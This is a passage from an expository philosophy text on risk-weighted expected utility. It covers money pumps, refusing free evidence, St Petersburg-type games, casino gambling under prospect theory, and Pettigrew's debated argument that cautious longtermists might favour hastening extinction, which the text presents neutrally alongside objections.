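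Another of Gustafsson's pumps uses both Allais choices. A coin flip decides whether Rhoda holds L₂ or L₃. She can then pay 0.005 to swap L₂ for L₁, or L₃ for L₄. She pays in either case, because L₁ is worth 0.0079 more to her than L₂, and L₄ is worth 0.0099 more than L₃. But before the coin lands, her overall chances are 45% for nothing, 50% for $1 million and 5% for $5 million with or without the swaps, so she pays 0.005 and gains nothing. If she foresees that she will pay to swap, she will pay 0.004 in advance to cancel the swaps, although she could have declined them without paying.

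Gustafsson's argument applies even to someone who never meets such a dealer, because it assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation. The dealer only exposes the conflict. The argument depends most on separability, Hammond's assumption that a choice should depend only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

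Rhoda can avoid the pumps by sticking to her first plan, a strategy Edward McClennen called resolute choice. She refuses the 0.995 and, if she reaches the choice, takes the sure 1. Gustafsson asks how she manages this. If she still prefers the gamble, all things considered, she is choosing against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the pumps only by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. If making the plan leaves her unable to gamble, she had a way of binding herself that was not in the original decision tree, and we can change the case so that using it isn't worthwhile. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational once her reasons for the plan no longer apply.

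Mark Machina argued in 1989 that those reasons can still apply. In his view, Rhoda should keep counting the risks she has already run, including the 89% chance of 1 that did not come up. When she chooses, she then still compares 1 with 0.9901, and she takes the sure 1 because she prefers it. The algorithm of Li and colleagues similarly keeps a quantile maximiser to its plan by passing on a target that depends on the past.

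This answer requires rejecting separability. Machina's agent has good reason to reject it, since it is close to the sure-thing principle applied to decision trees, but doing so has odd consequences. Suppose Rhoda reaches the choice and can't remember whether the 89% branch would have paid 1 or nothing. She has to find out before she can choose, even though that branch can no longer affect what she gets, because she should take the sure 1 if the branch would have paid 1 and gamble if it would have paid nothing.

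### Sophisticated planning

Buchak also defends agents who plan around their later preferences. Briggs argues that such agents choose dominated strategies, meaning that another available strategy would give them a better outcome in every state. Suppose Rhoda receives a bonus of 0.005 if she leaves her choice open instead of settling it now. She knows she will gamble if she leaves it open, which is worth 0.9901 + 0.005 = 0.9951. She therefore gives up the bonus, settles on the safe plan and gets 1. Leaving the choice open and then taking the sure 1 would have given her 1.005 in every state.

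Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational when the better one is available, but she denies that it is available to Rhoda. Someone who pays full price for baseball tickets does nothing wrong if they have no discount coupon. If we think of a person as a series of selves who each decide for themselves, Rhoda is in a similar position. She can offer her later self incentives or remove some of her options, but she can't make that self's choice. She therefore can't choose, at any single time, both to leave the decision open and to take the sure 1 later. Briggs replies that the better strategy is available to Rhoda because she can carry out each step, even though she can't choose them all at once.

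Buchak compares the case to a game between two people. Each may make the best choice given what the other will do, and still both may end up with a result they like less than another possible one. Most theorists call this unfortunate but don't call either player irrational. If we instead think of one agent who persists through time and can choose a whole course of action, Buchak says resolute choice is the natural method, and a resolute Rhoda takes both the bonus and the sure 1.

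Her reply shows that critics can't combine the two pictures, treating the later choice as fixed while blaming Rhoda for not controlling it. She accepts that a defender of risk weighting also can't hold both that people should plan around their later choices and that the demands of rationality apply to a person over time. For most people this is a real loss, since we ordinarily criticise someone who predictably works against herself.

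Letting a coin choose between two options that Rhoda values equally can make her worse off. She finds 25 for sure exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives her a 50% chance of 25, a 25% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of 0, which is worth 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75 to her. She would give up as much as 6.25 to avoid the toss. Doody's *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* shows that strictly convex risk functions often rule out settling ties in this way.

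### Refusing free information

In Briggs's version of the example, the bonus comes with information about which event has occurred. Rhoda would pay to avoid such information even without a bonus. Suppose she must choose between L₃ and L₄, and someone offers to tell her first whether the 89% event has occurred. If it has, both lotteries pay 1 and her choice makes no difference. If it hasn't, she will choose L₃, because the gamble is then worth 1.65 to her. Learning first is therefore equivalent to choosing L₃, but she now prefers L₄, so she would pay up to 0.0099 not to be told.

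An expected-utility maximiser would never do this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers such an agent's expected utility, and raises it whenever the evidence might lead the agent to choose differently. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent can take 1 for sure or bet that a coin that has already landed shows heads, winning 1.8 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Without looking, the agent takes the 1, because the bet is worth 0.9 on average. If it can look first, it bets when the coin shows heads and takes the 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4.

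Rhoda would look at this coin too. Looking gives her an even chance of 1 or 1.8, which is worth 1.2 to her. Information that removes all uncertainty can't harm her, because she then gets the best available result in every state. The Allais information harms her because it rules out one branch but leaves the outcome of the gamble uncertain.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) reports that Wakker proved in 1988 that every theory that allows violations of the sure-thing principle leads sophisticated agents to refuse free information in some cases. Resolute agents can accept the information and ignore it.

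Buchak's defence is that evidence can mislead. In the example, learning first gives Rhoda 2 instead of 1 in 10% of cases, but nothing instead of 1 in 1% of cases. In that 1%, true information leads her to a choice that turns out worse than the one she would have made without it. For an expected-utility maximiser, the likely benefit of free evidence is always large enough to justify this risk, but it may not be for someone who cares more about the worst cases. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* raises a similar doubt about diversity training, which relies on people taking in accurate information about inequalities between social groups.

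If Buchak is right, refusing evidence can be a sensible way to pursue one's goals. She suggested in 2010 that refusing evidence might still be wrong for someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this suggestion, arguing that a cautious agent can also have reason to avoid evidence for the sake of accuracy.

Campbell-Moore and Salow consider an agent that is 65% confident that a claim is true. A test will move its confidence to 70% or 60%, with equal probability. Comparing the options requires a score for accuracy, usually the squared distance between the agent's confidence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), counted as a penalty. An agent with r(p) = p² that used this score would often consider some other level of confidence more accurate than its own, so Campbell-Moore and Salow divide the penalty by the larger of x and 1 − x, where x is the agent's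 confidence. Under the adjusted score, the agent considers its own confidence the most accurate.

Avoiding the test gives a penalty of 0.65 if the claim is false and 0.188 if it is true, which is worth −0.455 to this agent. Taking the test gives four possible penalties, from 0.129 to 0.70, and is worth −0.470. The agent does better to avoid the test because it gives so much weight to the worst case, being 70% confident in a false claim. Even if the agent averaged the penalties in the ordinary way, it would have no duty to take the test, because the two options would tie at −0.35.

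Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that every risk-avoidant agent with a smooth risk function faces cases like this, for any accuracy score that meets their conditions. In most of these cases, the evidence would change the agent's confidence only slightly. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether risk weighting is irrational or avoiding evidence can be reasonable. Their result depends on applying the risk function to accuracy as well as to ordinary goals. Buchak can hardly object to this, since she describes risk attitudes as a way of pursuing goals of any kind. In *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive* (2020), Campbell-Moore and Salow ask how risk-avoidant agents should revise their beliefs.

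### A hundred small bets

An older argument for expected utility is that those who maximise it do better in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument lost support as fewer theorists thought of utility as a real quantity that could add up over many decisions. But it is a natural objection to Buchak, who treats utility and risk attitude as separate.

Suppose Rhoda can bet on a fair coin, gaining 2 if she wins and losing 1 if she loses. The bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25 to her, so she refuses it. But a package of one hundred independent bets is worth about 41.5 to her. Its average gain is 50, and it loses money less than once in 2,000 times. Even a package of three is worth slightly more than zero.

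If Rhoda is offered the bets one at a time and sees each result before the next offer, she refuses all of them. Any earlier gains or losses are already settled, so she values each bet as she would on its own. She ends up with nothing, although at the start she would have paid 41 for the whole series. If she learns the results only at the end, she accepts the bets. After 99 unsettled bets, the hundredth adds 0.46 to the value of the package, close to its average gain of 0.5. Whether she bets therefore depends on when she learns the results, and she would again pay not to learn them until the end.

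Rhoda could respond by treating all the risks in her life as one large gamble. She would then accept the small bets, but she would also decide most ordinary matters almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does because, as Safra and Segal's results suggest, a small bet hardly changes which of her possible lives are worst. The risk function would matter only for choices that could affect much of her life at once. If she judges each bet separately instead, she keeps her caution but forgoes a series that she values highly. Johanna Thoma pressed this problem in 2019. A resolute Rhoda can accept the whole series in advance, but she has the same difficulty deciding how many future choices to include.

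Judging a whole life at once is also hard. Briggs objects that Rhoda can't simplify a large decision by valuing each part separately. For example, a 10/11 chance of 2 is as good as 1.65 for sure on its own, but only as good as 0.95 when she faces it with probability 11% and otherwise gets 1. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that in Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the chance of getting something strictly better, so changing one part of an option can change the weights in another.

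Buchak replies that Rhoda can still separate a decision into parts that don't overlap in value. Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed outcome has a utility between −50 and −30, and every other outcome between 10 and 30. Rhoda can therefore evaluate the cursed cases and the others separately, as long as the probability of a curse stays fixed. She can't evaluate the cases with and without a topping separately, because each group includes both good and bad outcomes. Buchak thinks we should often simplify decisions by dividing them into parts that don't overlap in value, since the curse matters more than the topping.

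The reply helps when one question dominates a decision, but not with small bets. A coin flip can come up either way in a good life or a bad one, so its result alone doesn't determine how Rhoda's whole life ranks among the possible outcomes. To evaluate the bet properly, she would need to know how good or bad the rest of her life might be.

### Allais with uncertain outcomes

The Allais choices involve large sums, so we might expect Rhoda to still make them when she considers her life as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a challenge to this from Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017), which is that a million dollars isn't a final outcome, because how good it turns out to be depends on health, family and much else.

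Suppose the utility of Rhoda's winnings could be up to 0.2 higher or lower than expected, with every value in that range equally likely. L₄ is then worth 0.933 to her and L₃ is worth 0.937, so she switches to L₃. She still prefers L₁ to L₂, so she now chooses as an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would. She switches once the uncertainty exceeds about 0.15 in each direction, because the million no longer guarantees a fixed utility and some of the cases in which she wins it already rank among the worse ones.

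A more cautious risk function restores the preference for L₄, but it can reverse the preference for L₁ over L₂. With r(p) = p³ and the same uncertainty, Rhoda chooses L₄ but prefers L₂ to L₁. With r(p) = p^2.5, she makes both Allais choices. But if utility can vary by up to 0.5 in each direction, no function of the form r(p) = pᵏ produces both. As the rest of life becomes more uncertain, a smooth risk function comes closer to expected utility with a differently shaped utility function, and expected utility can't produce the Allais choices.

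Buchak can answer that people who make the Allais choices set these other uncertainties aside, and that this is reasonable. But she then needs to explain why the same people shouldn't also set aside the other 99 bets in the series. Otherwise, how she frames a choice depends on whether the result supports her theory. This seems a more serious problem than the money pumps, because a resolute agent can avoid being exploited but still has to decide what to count as a single choice.

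One can reject expected utility without accepting Buchak's alternative. Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue in *Rational risk‐aversion* that expected utility forbids reasonable preferences, but that no existing theory of rational choice, including Buchak's, handles risk adequately.

### Writing risk into the outcomes

Some philosophers accept the Allais choices and keep expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. The simplest version is the earlier reply that getting nothing from L₃ would bring regret. Richard Pettigrew proposed a much more general method in 2015, which Buchak describes in her reply. He treats the same outcome in two options as two different outcomes, and gives each a new utility that includes its risk weighting. An agent that maximises risk-weighted utility then also maximises the expectation of the new utility.

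Suppose an option has outcomes with utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 30%, 30% and 40%. With r(p) = p², the outcomes have weights of 51%, 33% and 16%, and the option is worth 4.14. If we multiply each outcome's utility by its weight and divide by its probability, we get new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their ordinary expectation is also 4.14.

Buchak had thought that no such method could work consistently, because two outcomes with equal utility can appear in either order in the ranking and would get different weights each time. Pettigrew solves this by treating outcomes with equal utility as a group. She accepts the solution but objects to the numbers it produces. The best outcome in the example now has the lowest utility, although Rhoda would prefer to have it for certain. The order also changes when we move the zero of the original scale, which should make no difference:

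| Original utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences among options. The middle outcome has the highest utility in the first two rows, but the original best outcome has the highest in the third. We therefore can't use the new utilities to work out how much Rhoda wants each outcome, or even which she prefers. Pettigrew's method lets us write her rule as an expectation, but separate utility and risk functions explain her choices more clearly.

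Pettigrew also argues directly that Rhoda should maximise expected utility. He treats the value she gives each option as an estimate of how good it will turn out to be. Suppose she can bet 50 on heads, bet 50 on tails or keep the 50, and a bet leaves her with either 100 or nothing. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50. Rhoda values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected-utility maximiser and 6,250 for Rhoda. Buchak replies that Rhoda is ranking options as ways of getting what she wants, not predicting what they will be worth, and that she cares more about errors in the worse states. This is a good reply because giving squared errors equal weight in good and bad states assumes the risk neutrality that is in dispute.

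Other versions of redescription give the added features more content. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson let an agent care about what would have happened if it had chosen differently, so getting nothing can be worse when the agent could have had a million for certain. In *What is risk aversion*, Stefánsson and Bradley treat attitudes to risk as desires about chances. For example, an agent may want a 50% chance of $100 more than half as much as it wants the $100. These desires are supposed to explain many choices at once, and the agent still maximises an expectation, so the theory keeps the content that Pettigrew's method threatens to remove. But critics of Buchak who call it irrational to care about the spread of outcomes must now explain why it is rational to care about chances.

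Redescription also weakens the case against Rhoda. An outcome that includes regret about passing up a guaranteed million can't appear in a decision tree that never offered one, so some of the trees used in money-pump arguments become impossible. Gustafsson therefore limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This keeps expected utility from fitting every possible choice, but we must judge which preferences are rational before we can apply the theory to them.

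Regret passes that test more easily than risk does, because regret is unpleasant and most people would give something up to avoid it. But regret doesn't explain every Allais choice. Suppose a pill would erase Rhoda's memory of the choice before she learned the result. She could now accept L₃ if she had refused it only to avoid regret, but she would still take L₄ if she wanted the guarantee.

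## Extreme gambles and extreme caution under risk weighting

Even if a rational agent may weight outcomes by rank, some weights lead to extreme choices. Suppose a civilisation that survives will become either a utopia worth 100 or a dystopia worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. An agent with r(p) = p² who sees a 70% chance of utopia values survival at −100 + 0.70² × 200 = −2, so it prefers extinction, although survival has an expected value of +40. An agent with r(p) = √p who sees a 30% chance of utopia values survival at −100 + √0.30 × 200 ≈ +9.5, so it prefers survival, although the expected value is −40. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) gives the first case.

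In this example, an agent prefers survival when r(p) is above ½. The cautious agent (r(p) = p²) therefore needs a 71% chance of utopia, the expected-value maximiser (r(p) = p) 50%, and the optimistic agent (r(p) = √p) 25%. The three differ far more about very small probabilities. The cautious agent gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of one in a trillion, while the optimistic agent gives it a weight of one in a thousand.

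### Small chances of enormous gains

Take the stranger in Pascal's mugging, who asks for 5 and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest. If utility equals money, this is how much he has to promise:

| Risk function | Weight of a one-in-a-trillion chance | The agent pays if the promise is above |
|---|---|---|
| p² | 10⁻²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| p (expected value) | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10¹² |
| √p | 10⁻⁶ | 5 million |

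Caution means the mugger must promise a larger gain, but it doesn't protect the agent, because he can promise any amount. If he threatens a loss instead, caution means a smaller threat is enough. The agent with r(p) = p² weights a very unlikely worst outcome at about twice its probability, so it pays once the threatened loss exceeds 2.5 trillion, half of what an expected-value maximiser would require.

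The St Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ if a fair coin first comes up heads on flip n, raises the same problem without a mugger. The chance of winning at least 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the game is worth

2 + ¼ × 2 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/64 × 8 + … = 2 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 3,

although its expected value is infinite. But if the game pays 4ⁿ, its value to the same agent is

4 + ¼ × 12 + 1/16 × 48 + … = 4 + 3 + 3 + …,

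which is infinite again. A similar game exists for every risk function that gives some weight to every positive probability, because we can always make each prize so much larger than the last that the weighted step adds at least 1. Two things prevent this. Utility can have an upper limit, or r can be exactly 0 for small probabilities, as it is for a quantile maximiser.

### The St Petersburg game in cumulative prospect theory

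People's typical weights, which follow an inverse S, make small chances of gains count for more than their probability. In cumulative prospect theory, the usual value of a gain x is x^α, and the usual weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When p is small, the denominator is close to 1 and w(p) is close to p^γ. In the St Petersburg game, the step from a prize of 2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ adds value proportional to 2^(αn), and its weight is roughly proportional to 2^(−γn). Each step therefore contributes about 2^(α−γ) times as much as the one before. The total is finite if α is less than γ and infinite otherwise.

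In *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, Blavatskyy (2005) derived this condition and compared it with published estimates. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, so each step contributes about 21% more than the last and the game has infinite value. Of the eight experiments Blavatskyy lists, only two gave an α below γ.

Limiting the prizes makes the game's value finite, but it can still be unreasonably high. Suppose the game ends after at most 19 tails in a row, with a top prize of 2²⁰, about a million. Its expected value is 21, but an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters values it as highly as a certain payment of about 330. If the top prize is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, the expected value is 41 and the equivalent certain payment is about 24,000.

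In expected utility theory, a gamble with a finite expected value always has a finite expected utility if the utility function is concave. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proved that this guarantee fails in cumulative prospect theory. For example, a game that pays 1.8ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected value of 9. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, each possible payoff contributes about 10% more than the last, so the theory assigns the game an infinite value.

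The remedies Rieger and Wang consider include a value function with an upper limit and a weighting function with a finite slope at zero. The simplest weighting function they propose has a slope below 3, so a small chance never counts for more than three times its probability.

That limit makes it harder to explain why people buy lottery tickets. Take a ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of $10 million, which pays $1 on average. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, it is worth as much as a certain payment of about $140, which is far too much. With the same value function and a slope of at most 3, it is worth no more than 39 cents, so nobody would buy it for a dollar.

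### Planning to leave the casino

A lottery ticket offers a small chance of a large gain, whereas many casino bets are close to even. Someone who dislikes losses more than they like equal gains would refuse any one of these casino bets offered on its own. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, showed that such a person may still want to enter a casino, because choosing when to leave lets them turn a series of even bets into a small chance of a large gain.

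Suppose a gambler can make up to five fair bets of $10 each. He values gains at their dollar amount, weights losses 1.5 times as heavily, and weights probabilities with the function above and γ = 0.5. A single bet is worth −$1.77 to him. But he can plan to leave as soon as he is $10 down and otherwise play all five rounds. The plan gives him a 22/32 chance of losing $10, and chances of 5/32, 4/32 and 1/32 of winning $10, $30 and $50. It breaks even on average but is worth $3.65 to him, because he weights the 1/32 chance of $50 at about four times its probability.

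Once he starts playing, he no longer wants to follow the plan. If he wins the first four bets, he is $40 ahead and the plan is to bet again. At the start, the fifth bet appealed to him because it created a small chance of a larger prize. Now it is a coin flip between $30 and $50, which is worth $37.07 to him, so he leaves with the $40.

He plans to leave if he loses the first bet. Leaving at that point is worth −$15 to him. One more bet gives him an even chance of returning to zero or being $20 down, which is worth −$10.61, so he stays.

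In Barberis's model, a naive gambler therefore does roughly the opposite of what he planned. He keeps playing while he is losing and leaves once he has made some gains. A sophisticated gambler who can't commit to a plan expects that he would do the same, so he doesn't gamble. In our example, leaving at the first $10 gain and otherwise playing all five rounds is worth −$10.85. A gambler who can commit, perhaps by taking little cash and leaving his bank card at home, enters and follows his plan.

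In Barberis's analysis of a competitive market, casinos lose money on gamblers who can commit to a plan and recover the losses from naive ones. Sophisticated gamblers who can't commit buy lottery tickets instead, since a single draw gives them no chance to change their minds.

These results hold only if the gambler overweights small chances of winning. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money values every fair gamble below its average payoff, whatever stopping rule it uses, so it would never enter one.

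### When a naive gambler never stops

The deadline also matters. Without one, the naive gambler always has another long shot available, but with one round left, a gambler can only take or refuse an even bet. *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* gives an algorithm for naive and committed gamblers with a deadline, who may also use a random device to decide when to stop.

Suppose our gambler is $40 ahead and can make fair $1 bets for as long as he likes. He can plan to leave when he has either lost $1 more or won $19 more. He then has a 5% chance of leaving with $59 and a 95% chance of leaving with $39. The 5% chance has a weight of 0.156, so the plan is worth 39 + 0.156 × 20 ≈ $42.11. This is more than the $40 he would keep by stopping, so he plays on. When he reaches $39, a new plan of the same kind looks just as good. The same is true when he is behind, so he plays until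 his money runs out.

An upper limit on utility wouldn't stop the gambler. A smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over a change of a few dollars or cents, so his choice depends on whether some small chance has a weight above its probability. Making that weight finite at zero probability wouldn't stop him either. He will stop only if he can bind himself to his first stopping point or if the casino closes.

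A seller can exploit the same weights in a single sale. Suppose a customer has Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, including a factor of 2.25 for losses. The seller offers a 0.1% chance of gaining 500 times the stake and a 99.9% chance of losing it. The customer accepts, despite losing about half the stake on average, because for a stake of b they weigh the possible gain at about 3.43 × b^0.88 and the possible loss at about 2.22 × b^0.88.

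This is true for every stake, so the seller's expected profit has no upper limit. The example assumes that the customer can pay any stake and the seller can pay any prize. It also relies on the power function, which keeps the ratio of gains to losses the same at every scale. If the customer's utility is bounded, a large enough stake makes the bet unattractive, because the prize can no longer grow in value to match its tiny weight. A bound therefore limits the profit from one sale, but the seller can still offer many small bets to a naive customer who keeps coming back.

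### Pettigrew's extinction argument

One disturbing application of risk weighting involves extreme caution. Longtermists hold that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make it good. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) grants their view of what makes a future valuable but replaces expected utility with Buchak's theory.

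His example has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extremely high level of pleasure, and pain counts as negative. The long futures last a billion years with 10 billion people alive at any time. We calculated the weights in the last column.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
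| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or one that raises the chance of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. In both cases, the probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. The first charity adds about a billion units of expected value, but a donor with r(p) = p^1.5 would rather support the second charity than do nothing, and would rather do nothing than support the first. This donor is only moderately cautious, since they value an even chance of 0 or 100 at about 35.

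The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, but this donor gives the miserable one almost five times as much weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, and the added risk of misery matters more to the donor.

Pettigrew needs four premises for the conclusion that a moderately cautious donor should support the second charity:

- The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends when we apply it to moral values.
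- Buchak's theory is the correct one.
- Donors should use their own risk attitudes, if these are reasonable.
- The values and probabilities are roughly as in the table.

He doesn't endorse the conclusion. He expects many readers to see it as a reason to reject the longtermists' account of value or their consequentialism, and he stays neutral about what to give up.

### How much depends on the numbers

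Pettigrew shows that the result holds under large changes in the chance of extinction and in how much a donation can affect it. Counting animals or artificial minds doesn't change the result, because they could also suffer in a long future. But the result does depend on how good the best futures are compared with how bad the worst ones are. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future somewhat less than three times as valuable, the donor with r(p) = p^1.5 would prefer to prevent extinction. A slightly more cautious donor, with r(p) = p^1.6, would prefer to hasten it even if the happy future were eight times as valuable.

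The probability of the happy future matters as much. Let p be the chance of the happy future and q the chance of the miserable one. If the two are equally far from zero in value, a donor with r(p) = p^k prefers to prevent extinction roughly when p^k is above q. If the happy future stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, this happens when p is above about one in 10,000 for k = 1.5, and above about one in 100 for k = 2. A longtermist who thinks a long happy future is even modestly likely can therefore be quite cautious and still want to prevent extinction.

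The result also depends on the family of risk functions. Functions such as p^1.5 and p² are almost flat near zero, so they give almost no weight to a one-in-100,000 chance of the best outcome. A donor with r(p) = ½p + ½p² values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 37.5, so they are almost as cautious about a coin flip as the donor with r(p) = p^1.5. But this donor weights the happy future at half its probability and the miserable one at 1.5 times its probability. The happy future therefore gets about 33 times the weight of the miserable one, and the donor strongly prefers to prevent extinction. We can't tell from people's caution about ordinary gambles which of these functions they would apply to such small probabilities.

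Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent misery, because we could instead work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever our attitude to risk, replacing some chance of a miserable future with a chance of a good one is better than replacing it with the same chance of extinction. They also doubt that a peaceful end is possible. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to take part, and other methods, such as war or runaway climate change, could make a long miserable future more likely if they failed.

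This is a strong reply to the practical advice, because Pettigrew's example depends heavily on the painless charity. But it doesn't refute the ranking itself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that earlier extinction might still be better than later extinction if those were the only options.

They also show that a cautious agent may not want to wait. Suppose there are two planets, with a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias. An agent with r(p) = p² would prefer extinction on both planets to this gamble on either. Humanity can go extinct now, or wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that it can, and it will go extinct afterwards whether or not it can.

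Going extinct now leaves the other planet's gamble, which is worth −2. Waiting is worth −15.5, because it gives a 35% chance of a utopia there, a 50% chance of an empty planet and a 15% chance of a dystopia. The agent therefore prefers to go extinct now, although waiting could only replace the gamble with something it likes better. As with Rhoda's coin toss, it values a mixture of two options less than either option alone.

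### Choosing for other people

Pettigrew's second argument applies even to donors who are not cautious themselves. It starts from Buchak's principle that, when choosing for someone else, we should use their risk attitude if we know it and the most cautious reasonable attitude if we don't. On her view, nobody could fault us for that cautious default.

Pettigrew supports the idea with an example of eight hikers roped together. Their leader must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope, where her fall would badly injure everyone. Five of the eight would continue and three would turn back, though all agree on the odds and on how good or bad each result would be. He thinks she should turn back.

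But he finds Buchak's principle too strong, because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse it. His version combines everyone's likely risk attitudes, gives extra weight to the cautious ones, and applies only when someone might be harmed. Since most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, he argues that all donors may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

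Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hiker case differently. They argue that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing the patient's attitude to risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh then question whether satisfying people's risk preferences makes them better off. Suppose one policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. Another gives Ann a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, and gives Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit. If Ann and Bob have Allais preferences, they can both prefer the first policy. But we can match the states so that the two policies always hand out the same benefits and differ only in who gets them. An impartial official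 would then have no reason to prefer either. They conclude that people's attitudes to risk probably don't reflect what is good for them, which weakens the case for deferring to those attitudes. A defender of Buchak could reply that impartiality requires only giving people the same prospects, not the same pattern of results.

Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist. In another of their examples, someone can have a child now who will be cautious and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child who will love risk and is certain to have a satisfactory life. If we must use the attitudes of those our choice affects, the parent will choose wrongly either way, because the first child's caution favors waiting and the second child's love of risk favors having the first child.

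### Climate policy and charity

Buchak applied her own principle to climate change in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). According to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, she uses an argument similar to Pettigrew's to support aggressive action.

A simple case shows how caution can have this effect. Suppose that without action there is a 10% chance of a loss of 40, and that a policy would remove this risk in exchange for a certain loss of 5. The expected loss without the policy is 4, so an expected-value maximiser rejects it. An agent with r(p) = p² gives the loss of 40 a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so it counts for 7.6 and the agent accepts the policy. Unlike hastening extinction, this policy makes a bad future less likely without giving up the good ones, so most of the objections to Pettigrew's practical advice don't apply, though the objections to using other people's risk attitudes still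 do. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report that Buchak concedes that favouring cautious attitudes over bold ones looks unprincipled, and that its main support is its fit with our intuitions about cases.

In charitable giving, as with Rhoda's small bets, the effect of caution depends on what the donor counts as one gamble. Suppose one programme saves 5 lives for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If the donor evaluates each programme alone with r(p) = p², the risky one is worth only 0.1 lives, so the donor chooses the safe one. But a donor who cares about the total number of lives saved in the world must also consider whatever else affects that total. If those other factors make every total from 0 to a million equally likely, the risky programme adds about 9.99 lives to the risk-weighted value and the safe one adds 5, so the donor chooses the risky one.

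Pettigrew's charities are different because they change the probabilities of the best and worst possible outcomes for the whole world. A cautious, impartial donor would therefore be nearly neutral about risk in most ordinary giving but very cautious about the survival of humanity.

### Infinitely extreme risk attitudes

In the version of Buchak's theory that Easwaran generalises, r must be continuous and strictly increasing, which rules out maximin's step function. Easwaran allows infinite caution by keeping r strictly increasing but letting it rise to infinity, as in r(p) = −log(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

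The worst outcome therefore always has infinite weight. The agent prefers the option whose worst outcome is better. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, it compares the remaining outcomes using finite weights.

To see the difference from maximin, compare an even chance of 2 or 0 with equal chances of 2, x and 0, where x is between 0 and 2. Both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. The table shows the x at which each agent is indifferent. A lower x means more caution.

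| Rule | Indifferent when x is |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.833 |
| r(p) = −log(1 − p) | 0.830 |
| r(p) = tan(πp/2) | 0.732 |
| Classic maximin | anything, since only the worst outcome counts |
| Leximin | nothing, since it always prefers the second option |

Leximin compares the worst outcomes and their probabilities first, then the next worst, and so on, regardless of how far apart the outcomes are. Once the worst outcomes tie, the agent with r(p) = −log(1 − p) is hardly more cautious in this comparison than the one with r(p) = p². It also respects dominance, whereas classic maximin is indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of a prize. Easwaran finds that his rule breaks two of Buchak's axioms, while leximin breaks four and classic maximin breaks six. He adds that for any single comparison between options with finitely many outcomes, some very cautious finite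 risk function makes the same choice for the same reason.

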